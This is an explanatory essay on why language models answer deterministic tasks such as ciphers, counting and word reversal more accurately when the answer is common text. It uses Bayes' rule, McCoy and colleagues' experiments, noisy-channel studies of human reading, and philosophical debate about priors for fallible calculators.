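# Deterministic tasks and the rational use of priors over answers

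## Why a common answer is easier for a language model than a rare one

In a deterministic task, the input and instructions fix exactly one correct output. Examples include reversing a list of words, counting the letters in a list, and decoding a message in a named cipher. How often an answer appears in text doesn't affect whether it is correct, yet large language models do these tasks better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted lists of letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, a number people write less often.

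The main evidence for this pattern comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They used next-word prediction and Bayes' rule to predict the pattern from how developers train language models, then tested the prediction with experiments.

### Next-word prediction

A language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words.) *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work, gives the example of a text that begins "I wrote a", where the model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". The model's numerical parameters are random at first. During training, a program runs the model over a vast amount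 of internet text, compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable in future. To produce text, the model picks a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then train models further, for instance to follow instructions, but next-word prediction made up most of the training for the models in these experiments.

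The same predictions give the probability of a whole string, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These products are tiny, so researchers usually report their logarithms, which are negative and closer to zero for more probable strings. "Probable" here means likely to appear as text, not necessarily true or sensible, although sensible sentences do tend to be more probable than scrambled ones. For numbers, McCoy and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting how often each one occurs in a large collection of web pages, where 30 appears far more often than 29.

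### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to combine what was already likely with what the evidence shows. For a candidate answer and a piece of evidence it reads:

P(answer | evidence) = P(evidence | answer) × P(answer) / P(evidence)

P(answer) is the prior, the probability of the answer before considering the evidence. When the candidates are possible outputs of a task, this is the output prior, the probability of each output before considering the particular input. P(evidence | answer) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that answer is correct. The left-hand side, P(answer | evidence), is the posterior, the probability of the answer given the evidence. P(evidence) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking of the candidates depends only on the likelihood times the prior.

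A convenient example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The best-known version online is rot-13, which uses a shift of thirteen. People on forums use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers.

Suppose someone is decoding a rot-13 message by hand and has got as far as "their names were ... for security reasons", with one word missing. The cipher has "punagrq" there, which stands for "chanted". Had the word been "changed", the cipher would have had "punatrq", a difference of one letter. The decoder works in a hurry and gets "chanted". How far should they trust it? Take some invented numbers. In sentences like this one "changed" is the right word 99 times in 100 and "chanted" once, and no other word is possible. When the word really is "chanted", the decoder gets "chanted"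 90% of the time. When it is "changed", a slip produces "chanted" 5% of the time. The two products are then:

- for "chanted", 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- for "changed", 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives a posterior of about 15% for "chanted" and 85% for "changed". So "changed" is the better bet, even though the decoder arrived at "chanted". If the decoder never made mistakes, the likelihood of getting "chanted" when the word is "changed" would be zero. The posterior for "changed" would then be zero too, and the posterior for "chanted" would be 100%, even though it is a rare word.

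McCoy and colleagues treat a language model's input as evidence about the correct output. In a deterministic task, only one output fits the input, so the true likelihood is zero for every other candidate and the prior has no effect. But a neural network has to estimate the likelihood from its training, and they expected the estimate to be imperfect, leaving several candidates with a likelihood above zero. The prior favours the common ones among these, so they predicted that a common answer would be easier for the model than a rare one. This analysis describes the problem the model has to solve. McCoy and colleagues expressly do not claim that the network computes a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

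### The 2023 experiments

They tested GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks. Ten involve applying a rule: shift ciphers, a cipher based on the layout of a keyboard, Pig Latin, reversing the order of words, swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying three-digit numbers and applying a linear function. The eleventh asked for the birthdays of public figures, which no one can work out from the name alone. They ran both models at temperature zero, so that each model always took its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. They asked for the answer directly, without a chain of thought (intermediate steps written out before the final answer).

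McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected language models to make a fair number of mistakes, because comparing error rates across conditions requires a model that makes some errors. They claim that some answers are harder for a model than others, but not that any of these tasks is beyond language models. They note that a model with access to a programming language could do most of them easily.

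For the tasks with whole sentences as answers, they needed sentences that differed in probability and in as little else as possible. The high-probability set consisted of 100 sentences from recent articles on Global Voices, a news site. To pick them, they had GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, score every sentence by its most surprising word, and kept those in which no word was very surprising. For the medium-probability set they used another model, RoBERTa, to replace words in these sentences, one at a time, with less likely words of the same length, and then chose by hand a version that was still grammatical. For the low-probability set they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving only the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

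- high: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-2 gave the three sets of sentences average log probabilities of −58.4, −86.3 and −144.5. In rot-13, the same sentences are all gibberish and about equally improbable, with averages between −302.6 and −306.9. The sets also have the same average length. A difference in decoding accuracy between them is therefore hard to attribute to the input.

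There were large differences. These are GPT-4's accuracies at the two ends of the scale:

| Task | High-probability answer | Low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles back into place | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Counting letters | 97% (answer 30) | 17% (answer 29) |

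With 100 sentences in each set, chance could move the cipher figures by a few points, far too little to explain the 38-point gap. The article-swapping result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a common answer from that of a common question, because the input and output share nearly all their words. McCoy and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that the output mattered more than the input. The acronym effect is small for GPT-4, but with 1,000 examples per condition, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

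The most telling comparison is between encoding and decoding in rot-13, which are the same operation because shifting by thirteen twice in a 26-letter alphabet restores the original. On the high-probability sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding cipher into English but only 21% when encoding the same English into cipher. If accuracy depended only on how well it had learned the letter substitutions, the two scores would be about the same. GPT-4 did better when the ordinary English was the output rather than the input. Word reversal is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 again did better when producing ordinary English, scoring 97% compared with 86% when producing reversed text.

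### What the wrong answers look like

The Bayesian account predicts that errors on rare answers should drift towards common text. Low accuracy alone doesn't show this, because odd text could just be hard to handle. To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took their high-probability sentences and changed one word in each to an unlikely but grammatical word that differed by at most two letter edits. They encoded the new sentences in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them. Both models produced the original sentence more often than the correct one. In the sentence about chanted names, which comes from this test, GPT-4 answered that the names were "changed". It also turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own".

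The models favored common answers more strongly when they were less able to do the task. In web text, shifts of one, three and thirteen are by far the most common shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three. It scored below 3% on every shift other than the three common ones, including 2% on a shift of two, which is no more complicated than one or three. Its wrong answers on these rarer shifts often had almost nothing to do with the input. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, encoded with a shift of ten, it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a nearly flat likelihood. If the evidence is about equally probable under every answer, the posterior is close to the prior, and famous quotations have a high prior.

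Language models also count more accurately when the correct number is common in web text. McCoy and colleagues asked models to count the items in 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100, and accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting letters, the rank correlations were 0.88 for frequency and 0.76 for size. Small numbers are also common, so a second test controlled for size. It used the twelve numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as frequent as each of their neighbours within two places, and compared them with those neighbours, which are equally large on average. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers. All twelve are multiples of five, so the test does not separate frequency from roundness, but roundness is presumably why people write these numbers so often.

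A solver that answered "30" to every list of roughly that length would score perfectly on lists of 30 and fail on lists of 29, without counting either well. GPT-4 did answer "30" to a list of 29 letters in the example McCoy and colleagues give. A tendency to give the common answer can therefore produce both high accuracy on that answer and low accuracy on its neighbour. The 97% figure is thus no evidence that the model computes more carefully when the answer is common.

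These results are for models from 2023. McCoy and colleagues extended the tests in 2024 to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the effect of output probability in nearly every case. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Counting errors persist in 2026, although *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 loses count at about 317 items.

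### Fault or sound inference

McCoy and colleagues say that probability should not matter in these settings. The cipher decodes to "chanted", so a model that answers "changed" is wrong. But they chose that sentence because it was improbable, and they note that favouring probable text is welcome when it leads a model to correct a typing error. The hurried decoder in the example above, who had "chanted" on the page and odds of better than five to one in favour of "changed", would have been right to write "changed", because decoders make mistakes. Language models make mistakes too, so their reliance on probability could be either a habit from text prediction that does not belong in a task with a fixed answer, or a sound use of information by an unreliable calculator.

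## The objection that a fixed answer leaves a prior nothing to add

The argument for calling this reliance on probability a fault starts from the definition of a deterministic task:

1. The input and the instructions together fix exactly one correct answer.
2. The solver has the input and the instructions.
3. So, given what the solver has, the correct answer has a probability of 1 and every other answer has a probability of 0.
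4. Weighting the answers by a prior can change these probabilities only by moving some probability from the correct answer to wrong ones.

The conclusion is that a prior over answers can only hurt. McCoy and colleagues accept something close to the first three steps when they say that probability should not matter in these tasks. But their claim is weaker than the conclusion, and only the weaker claim is true for a solver that follows Bayes' rule.

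### Why the prior cancels

Write x for the input, y* for the correct answer and y for any candidate answer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of the correct answer as

P(y* | x) = P(x | y*) × P(y*) / Σ P(x | y) × P(y)

where the sum runs over all candidates. In a deterministic task P(x | y) is zero for every y except y*, because nobody could have received the input x if some other answer were correct. All the terms in the sum but one are therefore zero, which leaves

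P(y* | x) = P(x | y*) × P(y*) / (P(x | y*) × P(y*)) = 1

The prior P(y*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, whether it is one in two or one in a billion. The prior causes trouble only if it gives the correct answer a probability of exactly zero, because the fraction is then 0/0, which is undefined. This seldom happens with language models because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, neural networks rarely output a probability of exactly zero.

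The fourth step of the objection treats weighting by a prior as if it were averaging. Suppose a solver is certain that a word is "chanted", but its prior gives "changed" 99%. If it averaged the two, with 90% of the weight on its own verdict and 10% on the prior, it would give "changed" about 10%, and the prior would have made its answer worse. Bayes' rule instead multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is zero for "changed", so the result is zero whatever the prior. When the likelihood is perfect, applying a prior by Bayes' rule therefore neither helps nor harms the solver.

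For a prior to do harm, some wrong answer y′ has to overtake the correct one, which happens when

P(y′) / P(y*) > P(x | y*) / P(x | y′)

If the likelihood of y′ is zero, no prior can satisfy this, however lopsided. In the last section's example of the hurried decoder, two answers had a likelihood above zero. The decoder's own result, used as evidence, favoured "chanted" by 18 to 1, but the prior favoured the other answer by 99 to 1 and outweighed it. If the prior had been only 10 to 1, "chanted" would have remained the more probable answer.

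A prior also needs at least two answers with nonzero likelihood to help. When the likelihood favours a wrong answer, the prior may correct it. The condition that makes harm possible therefore makes benefit possible too, with one exception. If a solver's likelihoods always rank the correct answer first, but by too small a margin, a prior could turn some of its right answers into wrong ones but never the reverse. Such a solver underestimates its own reliability. If it corrected its likelihoods, those of the wrong answers would drop to zero and the prior would again have no effect.

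### Ideal solvers and rare answers

The claim that a prior "can only hurt" could be about an ideal solver, which has exact likelihoods and makes no calculation errors. The claim is then false, because the cancellation shows that such a solver always reaches the correct answer from any prior that doesn't exclude it.

It could also be a claim about single questions whose correct answer is rare, and then it is true. If the correct answer has a lower prior than every rival still in contention, using the prior always gives it a lower posterior than equal priors would. Suppose the decoder has "chanted" on the page and the word really is "chanted". Equal priors would give the right word 95%, while the unequal prior gives it 15%. But if the word is "changed" and the decoder has made a mistake, the page looks exactly the same, and the unequal prior raises the right word from 5% to 85%.

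The decoder can't tell these two situations apart, because picking out the questions on which the prior hurts requires seeing the answers, and a solver that could see them would not need a prior. Whether the prior is worth using therefore depends on how often each kind of question comes up, and an error on one rare answer doesn't show that it isn't. McCoy and colleagues' test with altered sentences contained only questions with unlikely answers, and they say they included it to reveal the strategies that models use, not to showcase failures.

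### Which tasks fix their answer

A few tasks are exceptions to the proof, though fewer than it may seem. The proof still applies to reversing a sentence, because each answer could have come from only one input. The likelihood is therefore 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest.

It doesn't matter how many inputs share an answer, as long as each input has only one answer. In counting, for example, a great many lists have 29 items. If the words in a list are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, any particular list of 29 has a probability of only 1 in 10^87 given that the answer is 29. But the same list has a probability of zero given any other answer, so the tiny likelihood cancels along with the prior in Bayes' rule. Sorting is similar, since thirteen different words can arrive in about 6.2 billion orders that all lead to the same alphabetical list.

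A cipher without its key is another matter. McCoy and colleagues always told the models which shift to use. Without that information there are 25 shifts to try. The cipher word "tmffq" decodes to "sleep" with a shift of one and to "bunny" with a shift of eighteen, and the other 23 shifts give no English word. A solver with flawless arithmetic can write out all 25 strings and still not know which one the sender started from. If the sender was equally likely to use any shift, every string has the same likelihood, 1/25, and the posterior depends on the prior alone. Say that people write "sleep" ten times as often as "bunny" and never send non-words. Then "sleep" has a posterior of 10/11, or about 91%. (People also use a shift of one much more often than a shift of eighteen, which raises the likelihood of "sleep" and strengthens the case for it.)

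With a longer message, usually only one shift gives readable English, so the solver can be almost certain of the answer. It still needs a prior to reach that certainty, because only the prior separates English from the other 24 strings. The sender had one message in mind, so the puzzle has one correct answer, but the input and instructions don't determine it. The objection applies only when they do, which is a stronger condition than having one correct answer, and it is easy to assume the stronger condition holds because the weaker one does.

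### Typing errors

Typing errors can make it unclear which task a user has set. Suppose a user asks a model to repeat a sentence that contains the word "prios". If they want an exact copy, the task is deterministic and the word should stay "prios". If they want what the writer meant, the intended word could be "priors", "prior" or "prions". To choose among these, even an ideal solver has to consider both how likely the writer was to use each word and how likely each was to be mistyped as "prios".

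Many psycholinguists think that people understand language in much this way. On the noisy-channel account, a reader treats the sentence they perceive as a possibly corrupted version of the one the writer intended, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested this with grammatical but implausible sentences, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". They asked readers questions such as whether the daughter received something. On a literal reading, she did not. A reader who answers yes has presumably assumed that "to" was left out before "the daughter".

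The results matched all four of the account's predictions. Readers should be more likely to infer the plausible meaning when fewer edits to the sentence would produce it. They should assume a dropped word more readily than an added one, because a dropped word must come from the few in the intended sentence, while an added word could be any in the language, so each particular addition is less probable. They should take sentences less literally when errors seem common, and more literally when the writer seems prone to saying odd things.

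Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, repeated the experiment with 40 healthy adults. For half of them, the surrounding sentences contained errors, such as "in the time of nick". The percentages are the shares of literal readings:

| Error the reader would have to assume | Example | Surrounding sentences clean | Surrounding sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
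| A lost word | "The shop sold the bike the student." | 47% | 36% |
| An added word | "The father gave the son to the car." | 63% | 57% |
| Two words exchanged | "The ball kicked the girl." | 89% | 70% |

Both conditions used the same test sentences and differed only in how often the source seemed to make errors. Readers relied more on plausibility when errors seemed more frequent. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes similar findings. Listeners interpreted the candle sentence as a similar but plausible sentence more often when the speaker had a foreign accent. In another study, readers who had seen many swapped words were more likely to interpret "the oven cleaned the grandmother" as "the grandmother cleaned the oven" than readers who had seen a mixture of errors.

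Researchers still disagree about where these readings come from. Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference*, argues that the 2013 results do not reflect noisy-channel inference. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes some accounts in which people understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only afterwards, while doing the task. Kane and Slevc, in *Evidence for integration of noisy linguistic evidence and prior expectations*, played the same kind of spoken sentences to two groups of listeners. One group answered a yes/no question and the other typed the sentence they had heard. Plausibility affected both groups, but very differently, and Kane and Slevc conclude that people rely on it more when a question draws their attention to the implausible meaning.

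Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, offer support from another kind of sentence. People readily accept "More students have been to Russia than I have", although it makes no coherent comparison. A model that multiplied priors by likelihoods of corruption predicted how acceptable people would find variants of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues treat the theory as a description of the problem readers solve, without committing to a mechanism. McCoy and colleagues treat their account of language models the same way.

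This is consistent with the objection, which applies when the task is to reproduce the words themselves. A reader who wants to know what the writer meant is like the codebreaker without a key, because the words on the page don't fix the answer.

### Repeating a sentence without correcting it

Language models have trouble with that task too. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning entries, "resisting correction", has 7,344 items. Each item gives an instruction to repeat the input, a few examples of sentences repeated exactly, and then a sentence with something odd in it, such as a spelling mistake or a changed word in a famous quotation. One such sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model has already repeated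 everything up to "follow", and the test compares the probabilities it gives to "prios" and "priors".

Crowd workers agreed with the literal answer on every item they checked. Small models usually got it right, and larger models failed more often. Accuracy recovered somewhat at the largest sizes in several model families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger prior on grammatical sentences, which is harder to override.

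This looks like the objection's best example, since the correct word is in the prompt and the solver only has to copy it. But the models may have failed because they took the task to be producing the intended sentence. The decline was steeper in two model families that developers had fine-tuned using human judgements of their output. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, because such training is supposed to make models better at following instructions. It is less surprising if people tend to prefer text without spelling mistakes, although the experiment did not test that. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that a single worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline with size on every contest task that had shown it. An example can make clear which task is meant, but it may also help in other ways.

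A second entry in the contest is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In "memo trap", the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", and the text so far is "Absence makes the heart grow". The instruction clearly doesn't ask for "fonder", yet most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge a small loophole, since a model could write "fonder" next and still end the sentence with "heavy". Even so, the familiar quotation seems to have outweighed a plain instruction.

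Some copying errors have causes other than a pull towards common text. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models which copy random strings accurately can fail to copy a single character repeated 300 times. Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many characters, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing.

The same question now comes up when vision-language models, which take images as well as text, transcribe documents. These models sometimes correct misspellings, but inconsistently. In a study of historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen model corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. A model that interpreted the task as correcting the spelling would presumably have fixed both.

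Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents and gave the pages to 15 systems as fully legible images. They told the general-purpose models to extract all the text and did not mention errors. On scrambled English words, such as "prbolem" for "problem", 27% of the mistakes made by the small model Qwen3.5-4B restored the original word, compared with 59% of those made by olmOCR, a model specialised in reading documents. However, olmOCR got only about 5% of the scrambled words wrong. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which read the characters without a language model, never restored a word.

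A further test shows that restoration depends on having a plausible alternative reading. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled its letters and in 6.0% when they had swapped in similar-looking ones. It never restored the original when they had replaced the letters at random, as in "xkpmewqi" for "standard". No common word resembles that string, so each has a likelihood close to zero, and the prior can't make any of them a probable reading.

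Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between types of system to the strength of their language priors. Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit that explanation well. As a general-purpose model, it presumably has a strong prior too, but it misread only 0.6% of scrambled words, and none of its mistakes restored the original. On unaltered pages its error rate was 0.35%, the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. More accurate reading of the letters would explain this without a weaker prior, since a strong prior doesn't cause errors when the likelihood leaves only one candidate.

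## How a fixed answer can be uncertain to whoever computes it

The objection's third step goes from having the input to having the answer. A decoder with a cipher message and the rule has everything needed to find the plain text, but doesn't have the plain text until the decoding is done, and may decode it wrongly. The argument for using a prior starts from this gap:

1. A solver gets the answer to a deterministic task only by computing it.
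2. The computation sometimes gives a wrong result, and the solver can't tell from a result whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. So what the solver learns is that its computation gave a certain result, and more than one correct answer could have led to that result.
4. When several answers could have led to the evidence, the probability of each depends partly on how common it is.

A solver that makes mistakes should take the prior into account, even though the input allows only one answer. Philosophers developed most of the argument for this long before language models existed, mainly by thinking about arithmetic.

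### Certain rules and fallible calculators

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that in mathematics "the rules are certain and infallible", but that the people who apply them often go wrong. He concluded that reasoners should keep a record of when their understanding has misled them and when it hasn't, and trust a new result accordingly. They should also trust it less when the question is intricate. In modern terms, he was asking people to estimate their error rate for each kind of task.

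Hume pointed out that mathematicians grow more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, and more confident again when their friends approve. This couldn't happen if they were certain from the start. He added that when accounts are long, merchants don't rely on the accountant's skill alone, but also arrange their books to guard against mistakes.

Hume extended the point to short sums. A long addition is a series of additions of two numbers, so if each of these were certain, the total would be certain too. Nobody is certain of a very long sum, so the short ones can't be completely certain either. The doubt about each can be tiny, since someone who gets 99.9% of single additions right has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand without a mistake.

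Hume thought the same reasoning applied to judgements about one's own reliability, which are also fallible and need further judgements to check them, and so on without end. He held that each new doubt takes away some of the remaining confidence, until none is left. If so, the argument for using a prior would also imply that nobody could rely on an estimate of their own error rate.

But doubting an error rate doesn't always lower confidence. Suppose an accountant expects to get 10% of long sums wrong, then admits that the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The chance of a mistake in the next sum is still 10%, the average of the two. Further doubts can raise the figure, lower it or leave it unchanged, so they don't have to lead to total scepticism. Hume himself did not accept the sceptical conclusion. He thought people can no more stop making judgements than stop breathing.

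The problem came back in the twentieth century, when statisticians developed the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. The theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, pointed out in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967) that someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win. The definition of π fixes the digit, but a person who hasn't computed it would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for such costs. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

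The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a solution in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He counts a statement as possible for a person unless that person knows it is false. People can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because they have never drawn the conclusion. Until they do, they can reasonably give the second a probability below 1. People can therefore learn by working something out, much as they learn by observing.

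*Rationality's Fixed Point* (Titelbaum 2015) points out that later theories that let a reasoner doubt some logical truths still require certainty about the simplest ones, those that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not". A theory that dropped even this requirement would put no limits on how a person's beliefs fit together. Loosening the requirements at all has odd results. For instance, a reasoner may be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates, a human, is mortal.

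Weighing a result against a prior is also a computation, and a solver that did it badly would gain nothing from trying. The argument for using a prior therefore applies only to a solver that is unreliable at the task but fairly reliable at judging which answers are common and which mistakes are likely. The hurried decoder in the earlier example is such a solver, since a person can miscount thirteen letters along the alphabet and still know that "changed" is a more common word than "chanted".

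### Splitting a restaurant bill

The best-known modern example is in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people have dinner, add a 20% tip and split the total equally. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The two have often done this before and usually agreed, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other, and each feels about as sure as usual.

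Christensen argues that the first diner should now be less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until the two are about equal. The bill is in plain view and determines the correct share. But the diner can't reason that the share is $43 and so the friend must have made a mistake, because the friend could argue the same way for $45. Christensen compares them to two equally good watches, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20, where wearing the first is no reason to trust it more.

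In a second version, the friend announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first diner doesn't need to reconsider. Christensen says this is because the diner can reject $450 on the ground that one share can't exceed the total, a check that fails much less often than mental arithmetic. Being very sure that $450 is wrong would not be enough, since people can be very sure of sums they got wrong. The friend has probably not made the check. Christensen adds that if his own arithmetic had given $450, he would have rejected the result at once, as schoolchildren learn to do.

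So it can be right to reject the result of a calculation because it is implausible, even when the question has one correct answer. But the check in this example uses the total on the bill, which is part of the input, so it is a second, more reliable calculation and not quite a use of an output prior. An output prior would have to make $450 implausible before anyone had seen the bill.

Suppose a diner remembers only having worked out a share of $450, and the waiter has taken the bill away. Dinner at restaurants like this one often costs about $45 a head and almost never costs $450. Misplacing a decimal point turns $45 into $450, so the diner should conclude that the decimal point is in the wrong place.

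### Conditioning on a signal

To put this formally, write s for the internal signal, which is the result that the solver's own computation gives, and y for a candidate answer. The solver's posterior is then

P(y | s) ∝ P(s | y) × P(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand sides still have to be divided by their sum. The formula is the same as before, with the signal s in place of the input x. The likelihood P(s | y) is how often the solver's computation gives s on questions whose correct answer is y. For a perfect solver, it is 1 when s = y and 0 otherwise, so the prior cancels as it did in the last section. If the solver makes mistakes, several answers can have a likelihood above zero.

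For the diner with no bill, take some invented numbers. Say that one dinner in 50 comes to $45 a head and one in 100,000 comes to $450. The diner misplaces the decimal point in one sum out of 200, and gets 95% of sums right when the share really is $450. The products are:

- for $45, 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001
- for $450, 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000095

So $45 is about ten times as probable, although the diner's own arithmetic gave $450.

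An answer that was improbable before a calculation can still be probable after it, as another of Christensen's examples helps to show. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, which the holder adds to get the number entered in the draw. Suppose that someone who gets 5% of such sums wrong adds the numbers on a ticket, and the total matches the winning number. Before the addition, the ticket had a one in a million chance of having won. But if it lost, a match requires a mistake that lands on exactly the winning number, which might happen in one mistake out of a million. Multiplying the prior chance of each outcome by the chance of a match given that outcome yields 0.95 in a million for a winning ticket and 0.05 in a million for a losing one, so the ticket has a 95% chance of having won.

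The million-to-one prior does not outweigh a fallible sum because a mistake in adding up a losing ticket would hardly ever give this particular total, whereas a $45 dinner can easily be miscalculated as $450. The likelihood therefore depends on both how often a solver is wrong and which wrong answers it tends to give, so two solvers with the same error rate can have good reason to treat the same result differently.

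In Christensen's own version, one person adds up the numbers and finds no match, and then an equally reliable friend adds them up and finds one. Christensen says the first person should become far less confident that the ticket lost. With the numbers above, the chance that it won is about 49%.

The formula also gives Christensen's verdict on the original disagreement. If the two diners make mistakes equally often and in the same ways, a result of $43 from one and $45 from the other is equally probable whichever is correct. The likelihoods are equal, so the posterior depends only on the prior. If shares of $43 and $45 are equally common, each answer has a probability of one half. If the restaurant has a popular set menu that comes to $45 with the tip, $45 is more likely to be correct.

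### An imperfectly estimated likelihood

McCoy and colleagues also attribute the preference for common answers to a likelihood that leaves several candidates open, but their likelihood is still a probability of the input. The model misestimates that probability and combines its estimate with the prior. In the signal version, the likelihood is the true frequency with which the solver's computation gives a certain result. The difference matters because a mistaken estimate can explain why a model favours common answers without justifying it.

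In the original example, the hurried decoder mistakenly turned "changed" into "chanted" 5% of the time, and "changed" was the better bet when it got "chanted". Suppose a more careful decoder makes this slip only 0.1% of the time but still assumes the 5% rate. It would keep answering "changed" whenever it got "chanted", even though the word would be "chanted" in about 90% of these cases. Using a prior is justified only if the solver's estimated likelihoods roughly match its real pattern of mistakes. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model's estimates do, and their argument doesn't imply it.

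McCoy and colleagues' argument predicts that the probability of the output should matter more than the probability of the input, which would distinguish the effect of the prior from the effect of practice. A model has seen common strings more often in training, so it may know more about them. They give the example of "time" and "emit", which have the same letters. A model has probably seen the enciphered form of "time" more often, which could help it both to encode the word and to decode it. This advantage applies to common inputs and common outputs alike, while the prior favours only common outputs.

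The rot-13 results fit this. When GPT-4 turned English into cipher, it scored 21% on high-probability sentences and 11% on low-probability ones, a gap of 10 points. When it turned cipher into English, the gap was 38 points. A prior over outputs makes little difference in encoding, because every correct output is gibberish and about equally improbable, but in decoding it strongly favours ordinary sentences. Part of the decoding gap may still come from the model's greater practice at decoding common words rather than from a prior.

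McCoy and colleagues' disclaimer that a model need not compute a prior or a likelihood applies to both versions. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates it, because departures from the ideal solution give clues about how the system works. They mention resource-rational analysis as one approach that uses these departures to identify possible mechanisms. The comparison with Bayes' rule therefore tests whether a solver's answers are sensible given its mistakes, but doesn't show how it reaches them.

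### The case for following the input

Some philosophers reject the signal version. They hold that the rational response is the one a person's evidence actually supports, and in arithmetic the evidence supports only the correct answer. On this view, someone who calculates correctly has no reason to give up their answer when they learn that they might have made a mistake.

Titelbaum defends this position with an example modelled on the restaurant bill. Greg and Ben are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem. Greg gets the right answer, Ben makes a mistake, and they then discover that they disagree. According to Titelbaum, Greg should keep his answer. The argument runs as follows:

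1. It is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids you to hold it.
2. Suppose your situation required a certain belief but also allowed you to think that rationality forbade it. If you held the belief, you would break the rule in step 1. If you gave it up, you would fail to believe something that your situation required. So no situation can do both.
3. From this, with some further argument, Titelbaum derives the Fixed Point Thesis, that any mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality.
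4. Now suppose that a large enough group of experts could make it rational for Greg to abandon his answer. They would do so by telling him that the figures in the problem never supported it, and it would be rational for him to believe that too.
5. But that belief is a mistake about what rationality required of him, which the thesis rules out. So a thousand experts can't make it rational for Greg to change his mind, and neither can Ben.

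The obvious objection is that Greg cannot know that he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum replies that the rule covers only what people should do if they have reasoned correctly, and that other rules determine whether they have. Ben may wrongly think that the rule covers him, but this only adds to the mistake he has already made.

Titelbaum admits that it "feels preposterous" for Greg to hold out against a thousand mathematicians, and calls this the strongest objection to the thesis. He accepts the result because he thinks step 1 is too central to the idea of rationality to give up. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* disagrees, arguing that the attempt to rule out rational mistakes about rationality fails.

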